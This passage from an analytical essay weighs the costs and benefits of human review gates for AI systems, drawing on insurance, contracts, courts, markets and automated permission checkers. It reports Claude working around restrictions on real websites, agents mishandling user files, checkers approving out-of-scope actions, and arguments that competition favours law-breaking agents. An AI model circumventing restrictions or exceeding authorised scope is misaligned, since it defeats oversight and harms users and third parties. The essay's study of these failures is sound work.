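Insurers prefer a human reviewer partly because they have long experience of insuring human mistakes. According to a Lloyd's Market Association report summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, an underwriter may cover a professional's failure to notice an AI's error but not a fault in the firm's own system. If an accountant approves a tax return that an AI got wrong, the claim looks like one for ordinary carelessness. If the software files returns by itself, one fault could affect every client at once, and the insurer may decide that the loss falls under a different policy.

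This gives firms a reason to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer catches very little. Lior and Madhok mention that scholars call such a reviewer a "liability sponge", a concept similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. Lior and Madhok also expect the preference for human review to weaken if AI systems prove very reliable.

There is less evidence on price. Francis-Pike and colleagues write that underwriters have begun to ask for human-in-the-loop procedures and that firms with strong controls are likely to get better terms, but they give no figure for the discount. Insurance Business' *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns* reports that some insurers tie AI cover to governance requirements. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) reports that more than two-thirds of 600 business insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for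 AI cover, but this figure doesn't measure how much they would save by having a human reviewer.

Insurers have too few claims to calculate a fair discount for firms with human reviewers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that firms using AI, as opposed to those making it, barely appeared in a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. If 1% of firms with reviewers made a claim each year, compared with 1.2% of firms without them, an insurer would need about 43,000 policies of each kind to detect the difference reliably in one year. Until they have enough data, underwriters have to rely on judgment and comparisons with other risks.

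Cyber insurers may be the first to distinguish explicitly between human and autonomous decisions. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying their existing wording, but some are discussing exclusions for an agent that works as designed and makes a costly decision by itself. Traditional cyber policies are designed for break-ins, whereas an agent may do damage with access its employer gave it. Such an exclusion would penalise the lack of a decision gate much more directly than Verisk's forms do.

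### Insurers that cover AI agents

Specialist insurers sell cover for the systems that, according to the forecast, will become uninsurable. Munich Re, AXA XL and the startup Armilla insure against risks such as poor model performance and made-up facts. Armilla's head of policy, Phil Dawson, told TPI Media Group that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight in decisions. Utah's prescription company, Doctronic, has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

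Testudo's policy covers firms that use other companies' generative AI, for example in a customer service chatbot. It pays for financial losses, injury, property damage, copyright claims and leaked data. According to Big "I", Testudo won't require invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes its cover easy to buy but limits what the insurer can learn about how a customer oversees its AI.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests agents before it insures them. Fortune (2025) describes its market as systems that act "without constant human oversight". *What is AIUC-1*, published by the voice-agent maker ElevenLabs, says the company's agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories to obtain AIUC's certificate. The certificate made it possible to insure agents that ElevenLabs' customers use. This is a vendor's own account, but it shows what the insurer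 wanted to measure. As with Utah's permits, evidence about the system's performance can replace some human review.

| Insurance | What decides cover | Does human approval help? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Whether the harm arose out of generative AI | Only if independent human work breaks the link to the AI |
| Professional policy with Berkley's exclusion | Whether the claim arose from AI | Very little |
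| Professional policy without an AI exclusion | Whether a professional made a mistake | Often |
| Cyber | Usually whether there was a security incident | Not usually, though some insurers are considering it |
| AIUC | Tests of the agent | Not necessarily |

A firm that loses one kind of cover may not be protected by its other policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* points out that the same hiring tool could lead to an employment claim, a claim against directors or a technology claim, depending on what the claimant alleges. If each policy has a different AI exclusion, the employer could pay for several policies and still have no cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that insurers make good governance a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. That would move insurance closer to the forecast if good governance included human oversight.

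### A damages pledge for human oversight

Customers might pay extra for human oversight if they could tell whether it was real. Suppose a hospital hires a firm that uses AI to help read scans. The firm promises that its radiologists can catch the AI's mistakes, but the hospital can't judge that from the reports. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Andreas Bauer models a solution in which the firm pledges to pay damages if its work fails and the client can prove it.

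The pledge must meet two conditions. Let *v* be the client's loss when the work fails, *L* the sum pledged, and θ the chance that the client can prove the failure. That chance falls by a proportion *s* when the provider and the checker rely on the same AI model, because the checker may make the same mistake as the provider and miss the failure.

1. To compensate the client on average, the pledge must satisfy θ(1 − *s*)*L* ≥ *v*.
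2. If courts enforce at most *m* times the loss, the pledge must also satisfy *L* ≤ *mv*.

Both conditions can hold only if *m* ≥ 1/(θ(1 − *s*)). The table gives the smallest multiple that works and the resulting pledge for a $100,000 loss.

| θ | *s* | Required multiple | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.25 | $125,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.79 | $178,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.13 | $312,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.86 | $285,700 |

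With the pledge in the second row, a careful firm that fails on 2% of jobs would pay out an average of $2,000 per job, and a careless firm that fails on 10% would pay out $10,000. If clients pay $5,000 extra for a pledged job, the careful firm has $3,000 left towards its reviewers' wages, while the careless firm loses $5,000. Only the careful firm can afford to make the pledge, so the pledge gives clients evidence of care that a brochure can't.

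Courts may refuse to enforce such a pledge because it exceeds the client's loss. American courts generally require agreed damages to be reasonable in relation to the loss, so Bauer sets the American multiple at one. At that multiple, the pledge works only if clients can prove every failure. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, striking down a payment clause as a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. They have upheld a default interest rate at four times the standard rate, so Bauer sets the English maximum at four.

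The firm must also be able to pay. If it has $500,000 of insurance, a pledge of $178,600 is believable. If the insurer withdraws and the firm has only $75,000 of its own, the pledge is worth little, even if a court would enforce it.

Bauer's main result is that a temporary loss of insurance can do lasting damage. In the model, a court enforces more than the client's loss only if it sees a legitimate interest in keeping capable human reviewers, and it sees that interest only where pledges can work. When firms lose their insurance, pledges stop working and people come to expect courts to enforce only ordinary compensation. That expectation remains even if insurance returns, so firms have no reason to make large pledges again. In the English example, losing cover for one period does no lasting harm, but losing it for three does. Across 24 combinations of service and country, pledges survive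 in 12 with insurance and in 4 after insurers exclude AI.

These numbers illustrate the argument and don't measure a real market. Bauer chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work and did not estimate them from data on pledges. Computer-checked proofs confirm part of the model's logic, but they can't confirm the legal assumption, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised an interest in keeping human reviewers capable. Bauer discloses running a compliance firm, Aegis Compliance and Strategies.

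The insurance assumption is also doubtful. The model treats the exclusions of January 2026 as a loss of professional cover, but Verisk's forms apply to general liability, which seldom pays for a client's purely financial loss. Berkley's exclusion fits the model better. Professional policies often already exclude extra damages that a firm has promised by contract, so many firms may never have had the cover that the model removes. Firms could also avoid the penalty rule by writing the pledge as a price adjustment, and Bauer shows that the harm from the trap can't exceed the cost of drafting such a contract.

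### What buyers ask for

Public buyers have begun to require human oversight in their contracts. In March 2025 a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to design for human oversight, in terms close to the AI Act's. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that adopts them can demand an override before the legal duty begins in December 2027.

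In the United States, a White House memorandum on AI purchasing, M-25-22, has applied to new federal solicitations since the autumn of 2025. When an agency buys high-impact AI, the contract must enable the agency to meet the government's own rules, including those on human oversight. A vendor may therefore lose the sale if agency staff can't monitor or stop its system. As under the rules for agencies, human oversight doesn't require a person to approve every output.

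Companies often ask vendors for certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. An auditor certifies the organisation's management system, not a particular product. A vendor whose product requires human approval for decisions and a vendor that relies on automatic limits could therefore both hold the certificate. Buyers that require it penalise poor management, which may include poor oversight, but not the lack of a human approval step.

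AIUC's certificate covers the agent itself, so a buyer can learn more from it about how the product behaves. The buyer still has to check which version and tools the auditor tested, because a certificate for last year's agent may not apply to this year's. Vendors pay for their own certification, as banks paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, but AIUC's founders say they also insure the agents and so lose money if their tests are too lenient.

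FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents*, which covers a vendor's announcement, reports that large companies' purchasing teams increasingly demand outside validation and that certification with insurance could become a standard requirement. If this proves right, an agent without a decision gate could become easier to sell, because a certificate would give buyers another reason to trust it.

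### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest public dispute over purchasing terms went against the seller that wanted human control. Anthropic, which had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The department said it had no plans for either use but insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

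On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation could also force defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

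Courts gave Anthropic only partial relief. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the government can exclude a supplier on these grounds.

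OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so this limit is narrower than Anthropic's.

The dispute shows that buyers don't always prefer more human control. A buyer that wants speed or freedom of action may treat the supplier's limits as a defect. But the department was defending its right to decide how much control to keep, and it didn't ask for software without a stop button. Few private customers could punish a supplier this way, because a company that dislikes a vendor's terms can cancel its own contract but can't order a whole industry to do the same.

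### What share prices show

Economists measure how investors react to bad news by comparing a share's return that day with the return they would expect given the wider market's movement. If a share that usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, the unexplained fall is 4.8 percentage points. To attribute such a fall to a lack of human oversight, researchers would need similar incidents at firms with and without that oversight, and no other important news on the same day.

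Famous incidents don't meet those conditions. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on 8 February 2023, costing shareholders about $100 billion, after an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot showed it making a factual error about a telescope. But Microsoft had launched an AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been worried about competition. Knight Capital's shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in the two days after its trading system failed. Investors were reacting to a loss that threatened to bankrupt the company, and staff had been overseeing the system throughout.

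Surveys find that companies with better governance report better results. EY's 2025 survey of 975 executives found that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* found that the companies getting the most value from AI were more likely to have rules for when a person must check a model's output.

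Neither survey shows that oversight caused the better results. A profitable company can more easily afford a committee, and a company that uses AI heavily has more reason to write rules for it. Executives also reported their own companies' results, and both firms that ran the surveys sell advice on AI. A stronger test would compare similar companies before and after a rule forced only some of them to add human review.

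Some investors penalise poor oversight after harm occurs. Glass Lewis, which advises large shareholders on how to vote, said in its 2025 guidelines that it might recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI materially harmed shareholders. Without such an incident, it generally wouldn't base a recommendation on AI oversight. The policy covers how the board supervises the company, so directors could satisfy it while letting a well-tested AI agent act alone.

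Anthropic's share offering is one recent case, though there is no control to compare it with. On 9 October 2026 the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Six weeks later the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

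The disclosure evidently didn't stop investors from buying, but it may have lowered the price. Anthropic had no public share price before October to compare with the offer, and expectations of growth could have outweighed any discount for weak controls. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, then stood about 45% above it by 4 December. The price moved too much over those two weeks for anyone to isolate the effect of a disclosure made in October.

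## Does a human gate cost more than it saves?

Courts and insurers seldom make a firm pay specifically for leaving out a decision gate. Where no law requires a gate, a firm will usually keep one only if the losses it prevents outweigh the wages and delay it adds. People who expect ungated systems to win think competition will make that test harder to meet every year.

### How competition removes the reviewer

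Hendrycks (2023) makes the evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, each generation inherits much from the last, and some versions spread faster than others. Nobody has to decide to give up control. A firm might start by checking its system's output carefully. After the reviewers go months without correcting anything, a manager removes them "in the name of efficiency". The firm then gives the system vaguer goals and access to its bank account, and rivals have to do the same or lose business. Hendrycks also expects competition to favour unscrupulous agents, because an agent that will break the law whenever the profit exceeds the fine has more options than one that never will.

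Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect companies with strict human oversight to suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage", possibly a fatal one. A firm can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow labour law for a reviewer but not for a model. Like Catalini and his co-authors, they expect good reviewers to become scarcer.

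Countries and armed forces face similar pressure. If a government requires gates, its firms may lose customers to foreign firms without them. In war, needing approval can make a weapon useless. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between drones and their operators, and a drone can't get a person's approval over a jammed link. If one army's drones can finish an attack alone, the other army has a strong reason to build drones that can do the same.

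The end point would be a company with no staff. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that such companies would have an advantage because they could copy and merge their AI workers. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay was roughly right. He developed it with two of the founders of Mechanize, so it is hardly independent support for their forecast. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* has a more modest example, a newsletter that collects articles, signs up subscribers and takes payments by itself. American law still puts people in charge of corporations. Delaware, for example, requires every director to be a human being. But the article argues that directors could do their duty by confirming that the software still outperforms people, without anyone double-checking its work.

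### Why human teams can still win

A firm that employs people can outperform an AI system that is more capable than any one of them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows how with an economic model. In its example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is pulled towards the weaker skill, so each person alone has a competence of only 1.8. Together they average 5 at each task, so their competence is 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both would be more competent than either person but less competent than the pair. Adding copies of the system wouldn't help, because they would all have the same weaknesses.

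The human advantage depends on AI systems staying poor at working together. In the example, output per worker is highest in a firm of *φ* / (1 − *y*) − 1 workers, where *y* is the workers' average ability to coordinate and *φ*, set at 1.75, measures the gains from dividing up the work. The best size is 6 workers when *y* is 0.75 and 34 when *y* is 0.95. Once *y* reaches 1, there is no finite best size, and a giant AI firm can suddenly take over a market.

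Current systems seem to be below that threshold. Imas and his co-authors cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and mention that OpenAI's researchers still find it hard to get thousands of agents to divide mathematical work productively. They stress that the model is not a forecast. Still, it suggests that several years of little change would be weak evidence that human-staffed firms are safe.

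### When a gate pays for itself

For a single decision, the comparison needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance of a harmful error
- *d*, the share of those errors that reviewers catch
- *H*, the loss to the deployer from one error
- *c*, the cost of the reviewer
- *w*, the cost of the delay

A gate pays for the deployer when *p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *w*.

Suppose 0.3% of decisions contain a harmful error, each error costs the deployer $2,000, reviewers catch half of the errors, each review costs $5, and the delay costs nothing. Reviewing every decision would save an average of $3 per decision (0.003 × 0.5 × $2,000) but cost $5, so the deployer would be $2 per decision better off without the gate.

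Suppose the firm can identify the 28% of cases that contain 80% of the harmful errors. Averaged over all decisions, reviewing only those cases saves $2.40 per decision and costs $1.40. With the same reviewers, the firm now gains $1 per decision instead of losing $2.

A legal penalty can change the result. If 1 in 10,000 ungated decisions leads to a $20,000 fine, the expected cost of each rises by $2, and full review then costs the same as no review. The expected fine must rise by another $1, to $3, for full review to match selective review. This assumes that the regulator treats a firm that reviews some decisions as harshly as one that reviews none.

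| Expected cost per decision | Errors | Review | Total without a fine | Total with a $2 expected fine | Total with a $3 expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $6.00 | $0 | $6.00 | $8.00 | $9.00 |
| Review of 28% | $3.60 | $1.40 | $5.00 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| Review of all | $3.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

If the regulator fines a firm only for decisions nobody reviewed, it would have to fine about 1 in 4,800 of them to make full review as cheap as selective review. If the regulator accepts selective review as compliance, no fine would be large enough to make full review as cheap.

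Even the $2 figure implies far more enforcement than most firms face. At that rate, a lender that made a million ungated decisions a year would pay 100 fines of $20,000, or $2 million. Colorado's maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, and the state usually gives firms 60 days to fix a problem before fining them.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. With the other figures unchanged, full review saves money once an error costs the deployer more than about $3,330. A shop that uses AI to approve $100 refunds would lose money on a gate, but a hospital that might have to compensate a patient for a missed tumour probably wouldn't. Reviewers can catch more errors by taking longer, but that raises *c*.

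Delay is usually a drawback too, and it matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a team of agents completes 1,000 steps in an hour, and 10 of those steps each wait ten minutes for a person, one after another. The job now takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, although people looked at only 1% of the steps. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They cite research finding that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it, and propose matching oversight to the authority an agent has, since too little creates risk and too much creates friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, but it is consistent with the example above.

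### What users do with approval prompts

Programmers have used agents longer than most workers, and many of them stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had evidently replaced the human gate with monitoring and a stop control.

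A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions that AI agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build products. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and they cover only one vendor's customers. Still, they suggest that human involvement was normal early this year.

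Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks risky ones, instead of the user approving each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of sessions began with the permission checks switched off. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. People apparently exercise judgment when an agent asks them about something substantial, which is an argument for fewer gates, placed at larger decisions.

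*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent do anything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script contains a command to delete files.

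### When a machine does the checking

These users could remove the human gate and still have commands checked, because a machine could do it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, which uses a machine check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

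With the earlier figures for *p* and *H*, the testers' review would save 82 cents per decision and the automatic check would save $5.34. The testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, or 0.6% of the total. For a firm that already has the automatic check, adding a human reviewer would therefore save only about 3 cents more per decision, which is less than almost any reviewer would cost.

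The trial probably understates how well people would do at work. The testers weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Obviously dangerous commands are also the easiest for software to recognise. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents on actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as deleting another user's files. The checkers wrongly approved 54–93% of them. They did better when told explicitly what the user had authorised, so some human work may move from approving actions to setting limits in advance. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

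Skipping the prompts also seems to save time. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The company didn't assign users at random, so those who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. If the prompts do account for the whole difference, each one costs about $2 for a programmer who costs $800 a day and answers 100 prompts in that time. At the testers' catch rate, approval would save money only if more than 7 in every 1,000 actions contained a $2,000 error.

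Other vendors are making similar changes. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its automatic review interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

### Firms that cut staff and hired again

Several well-known companies have replaced people with AI and then changed their minds. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, the work of 700 full-time staff, and would improve that year's profit by $40 million (Huxiu, *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了*, 2026). A year later Klarna was recruiting people again because the AI service had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, 2025).

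In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 customer service staff with a voice bot. Call volumes rose instead of falling, according to Quartz (2026), and the bank admitted its mistake. The market wasn't the only cause of the reversal, which Information Age reports followed weeks of pressure from bank workers. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* adds that the bank let the affected staff choose between staying and taking a voluntary buyout.

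Ford added 350 veteran engineers over three years after its automated systems failed to catch quality problems. It brought back some, hired others and promoted the rest, according to GoAuto, although headlines described them all as rehired. Quartz reports that Ford credits the effort with saving hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls. The cost formula helps explain these savings, since a design fault that costs $300 to repair in each of 100,000 cars costs $30 million in total, and preventing one such fault would cover an engineer's salary for years.

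None of these companies gave up on AI or went back to having a person approve every output. Klarna wanted its customers to be able to reach a human. Ford's veterans overhauled the AI tools. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that the company also expects them to get more out of AI. Quartz reports that an AI system at IBM handled about 94% of human resources requests but couldn't resolve the other 6%. These cases support keeping people for the difficult work and for improving the system, which is much closer to selective review than to a universal gate.

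Surveys suggest such regrets are common. Huxiu reports a Careerminds survey of 600 human resources staff who had been involved in layoffs, in which 54.6% of companies found AI-driven cuts not worth it because the AI needed more supervision than expected. According to Quartz, the workforce-planning company Orgvue found that 55% of business leaders who had cut jobs for AI called it a mistake. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work. But only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed had cut any staff because of AI.

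Some of this evidence comes from companies that sell related services. Careerminds provides career services to people who lose their jobs, and the finding that nearly one in three hiring managers had cut a job because of AI and later refilled it comes from Robert Half, a recruitment firm. The Washington Times (2026) points out that there is no reliable national count of such rehires. Meanwhile, American employers gave AI as the reason for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the cuts they announced that month, though some may have used AI as an excuse.

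Cutting staff doesn't reliably bring higher returns. Fortune (2026) reports a Gartner study in which companies with high and low returns from autonomous operations had cut staff at nearly the same rate. The best counterargument is in *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, which finds that American startups built around AI are 25% smaller than similar startups but have comparable valuations. However, valuations reflect what investors expect, and these startups still employ people.

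Customers might also pay for human involvement, a benefit the formula leaves out, but the evidence conflicts. In three studies with 1,025 people, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that computer games designed by AI alone did better than those designed by people with AI help. Telling buyers that a human had designed a game didn't raise what they would pay. But *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) cites a field experiment in which keeping a human specialist in the loop made clients rely more on the service and get more value from it. A human may be worth more where quality is hard to see, since clients often can't judge advice the way players can judge a game by playing it.

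### Harm the deployer doesn't pay for

*H* covers only the deployer's losses. If each error in the worked example also cost an outsider $8,000, full review would prevent $15 of harm per decision for $5. The gate would benefit society overall, but the firm would still lose $2 per decision. Competition can therefore lead firms to remove gates that benefit society, which is the main reply to the claim that ungated systems win because they are better.

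Law can move some of this harm into *H*, as Utah did when it stopped companies in its prescription programme from broadly disclaiming liability. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep doing this, because companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence the rules. Their account fits Colorado, which replaced its stricter act after pressure from businesses, but not Florida, where a bill to limit the liability of companies like Tesla failed to pass.

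Even an organisation that bears the whole loss may take too little care. Knight Capital was risking its own money and still hadn't automated its trading limit. Armed forces have made similar mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust it. A Pentagon advisory board later called for more operator involvement and control. Military competition can also push towards human oversight, at least when mistakes kill a country's own or allied forces.

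### Can a large market set terms for everyone?

A seller may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere if making two versions costs too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple switched to it worldwide in 2023. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. A second port would have required a second production line, while software can follow different rules in different countries.

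A decision gate is more like the app stores. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation, so a bank in Frankfurt could require approvals while a competitor in New York used the same product without them. European law is therefore unlikely to spread gates to the rest of the world by this route. Logs, overrides and stop controls are more likely to spread, because a vendor that has built them for Europe saves little by removing them elsewhere.

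Palmer (2026) warns in *The red flag for AI?* that countries which insist on gates will fall behind. Palmer compares them to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. Palmer would rely on testing, live monitoring and automatic circuit breakers, and keep human review only for the few decisions that seriously affect an individual. That exception includes most decisions covered by Europe's Article 22, so Palmer disagrees with existing law less than the comparison suggests. Still, Parliament didn't free light vehicles from the old restrictions until 1896, so a country can keep an expensive rule for three decades while others move ahead.

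### Moving to a permissive jurisdiction

Firms sometimes move to avoid rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit and whose governor welcomed them. They still had safety drivers, so Uber was avoiding the permit requirement rather than human oversight. The governor suspended Uber's tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

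Companies can move testing to another jurisdiction more easily than they can move their customers. A lender that wants German borrowers must obey EU law wherever it keeps its servers, and Doctronic can use Utah's exemption only for patients in Utah. Agents that write code or analyse data for other businesses are easier to relocate, but few laws require a human gate for that work anyway.

A company with no assets in a country can still be hard to punish. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* considers the possibility that someone designs an AI system so that nobody can trace its owner, partly to avoid tax and regulation. It proposes rewards for whoever captures such a system, but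 acknowledges that untraceable systems aren't a significant problem today, because owners normally identify themselves to collect their profits.

### What a disaster closes

A single disaster could remove AI systems without a human gate from a market faster than any insurer or court could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted, and a disaster could clearly interrupt it.

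The nuclear industry is the best precedent, and even the Fukushima disaster in 2011 closed it only in some countries. Japan had shut down all of its reactors by May 2012 and has since restarted only some of them. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last in 2023. China paused approvals for new plants but resumed them in 2012 and kept building.

Accidents with driverless cars have had narrower effects. Waymo began selling rides in the Phoenix area in December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death there, though Uber gave up its self-driving division in 2020. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 didn't stop Waymo either. Regulators could treat each accident as one company's failure because competitors ran different software and had their own safety records. That would be harder with AI agents if the same fault appeared in thousands of businesses that relied on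 one model.
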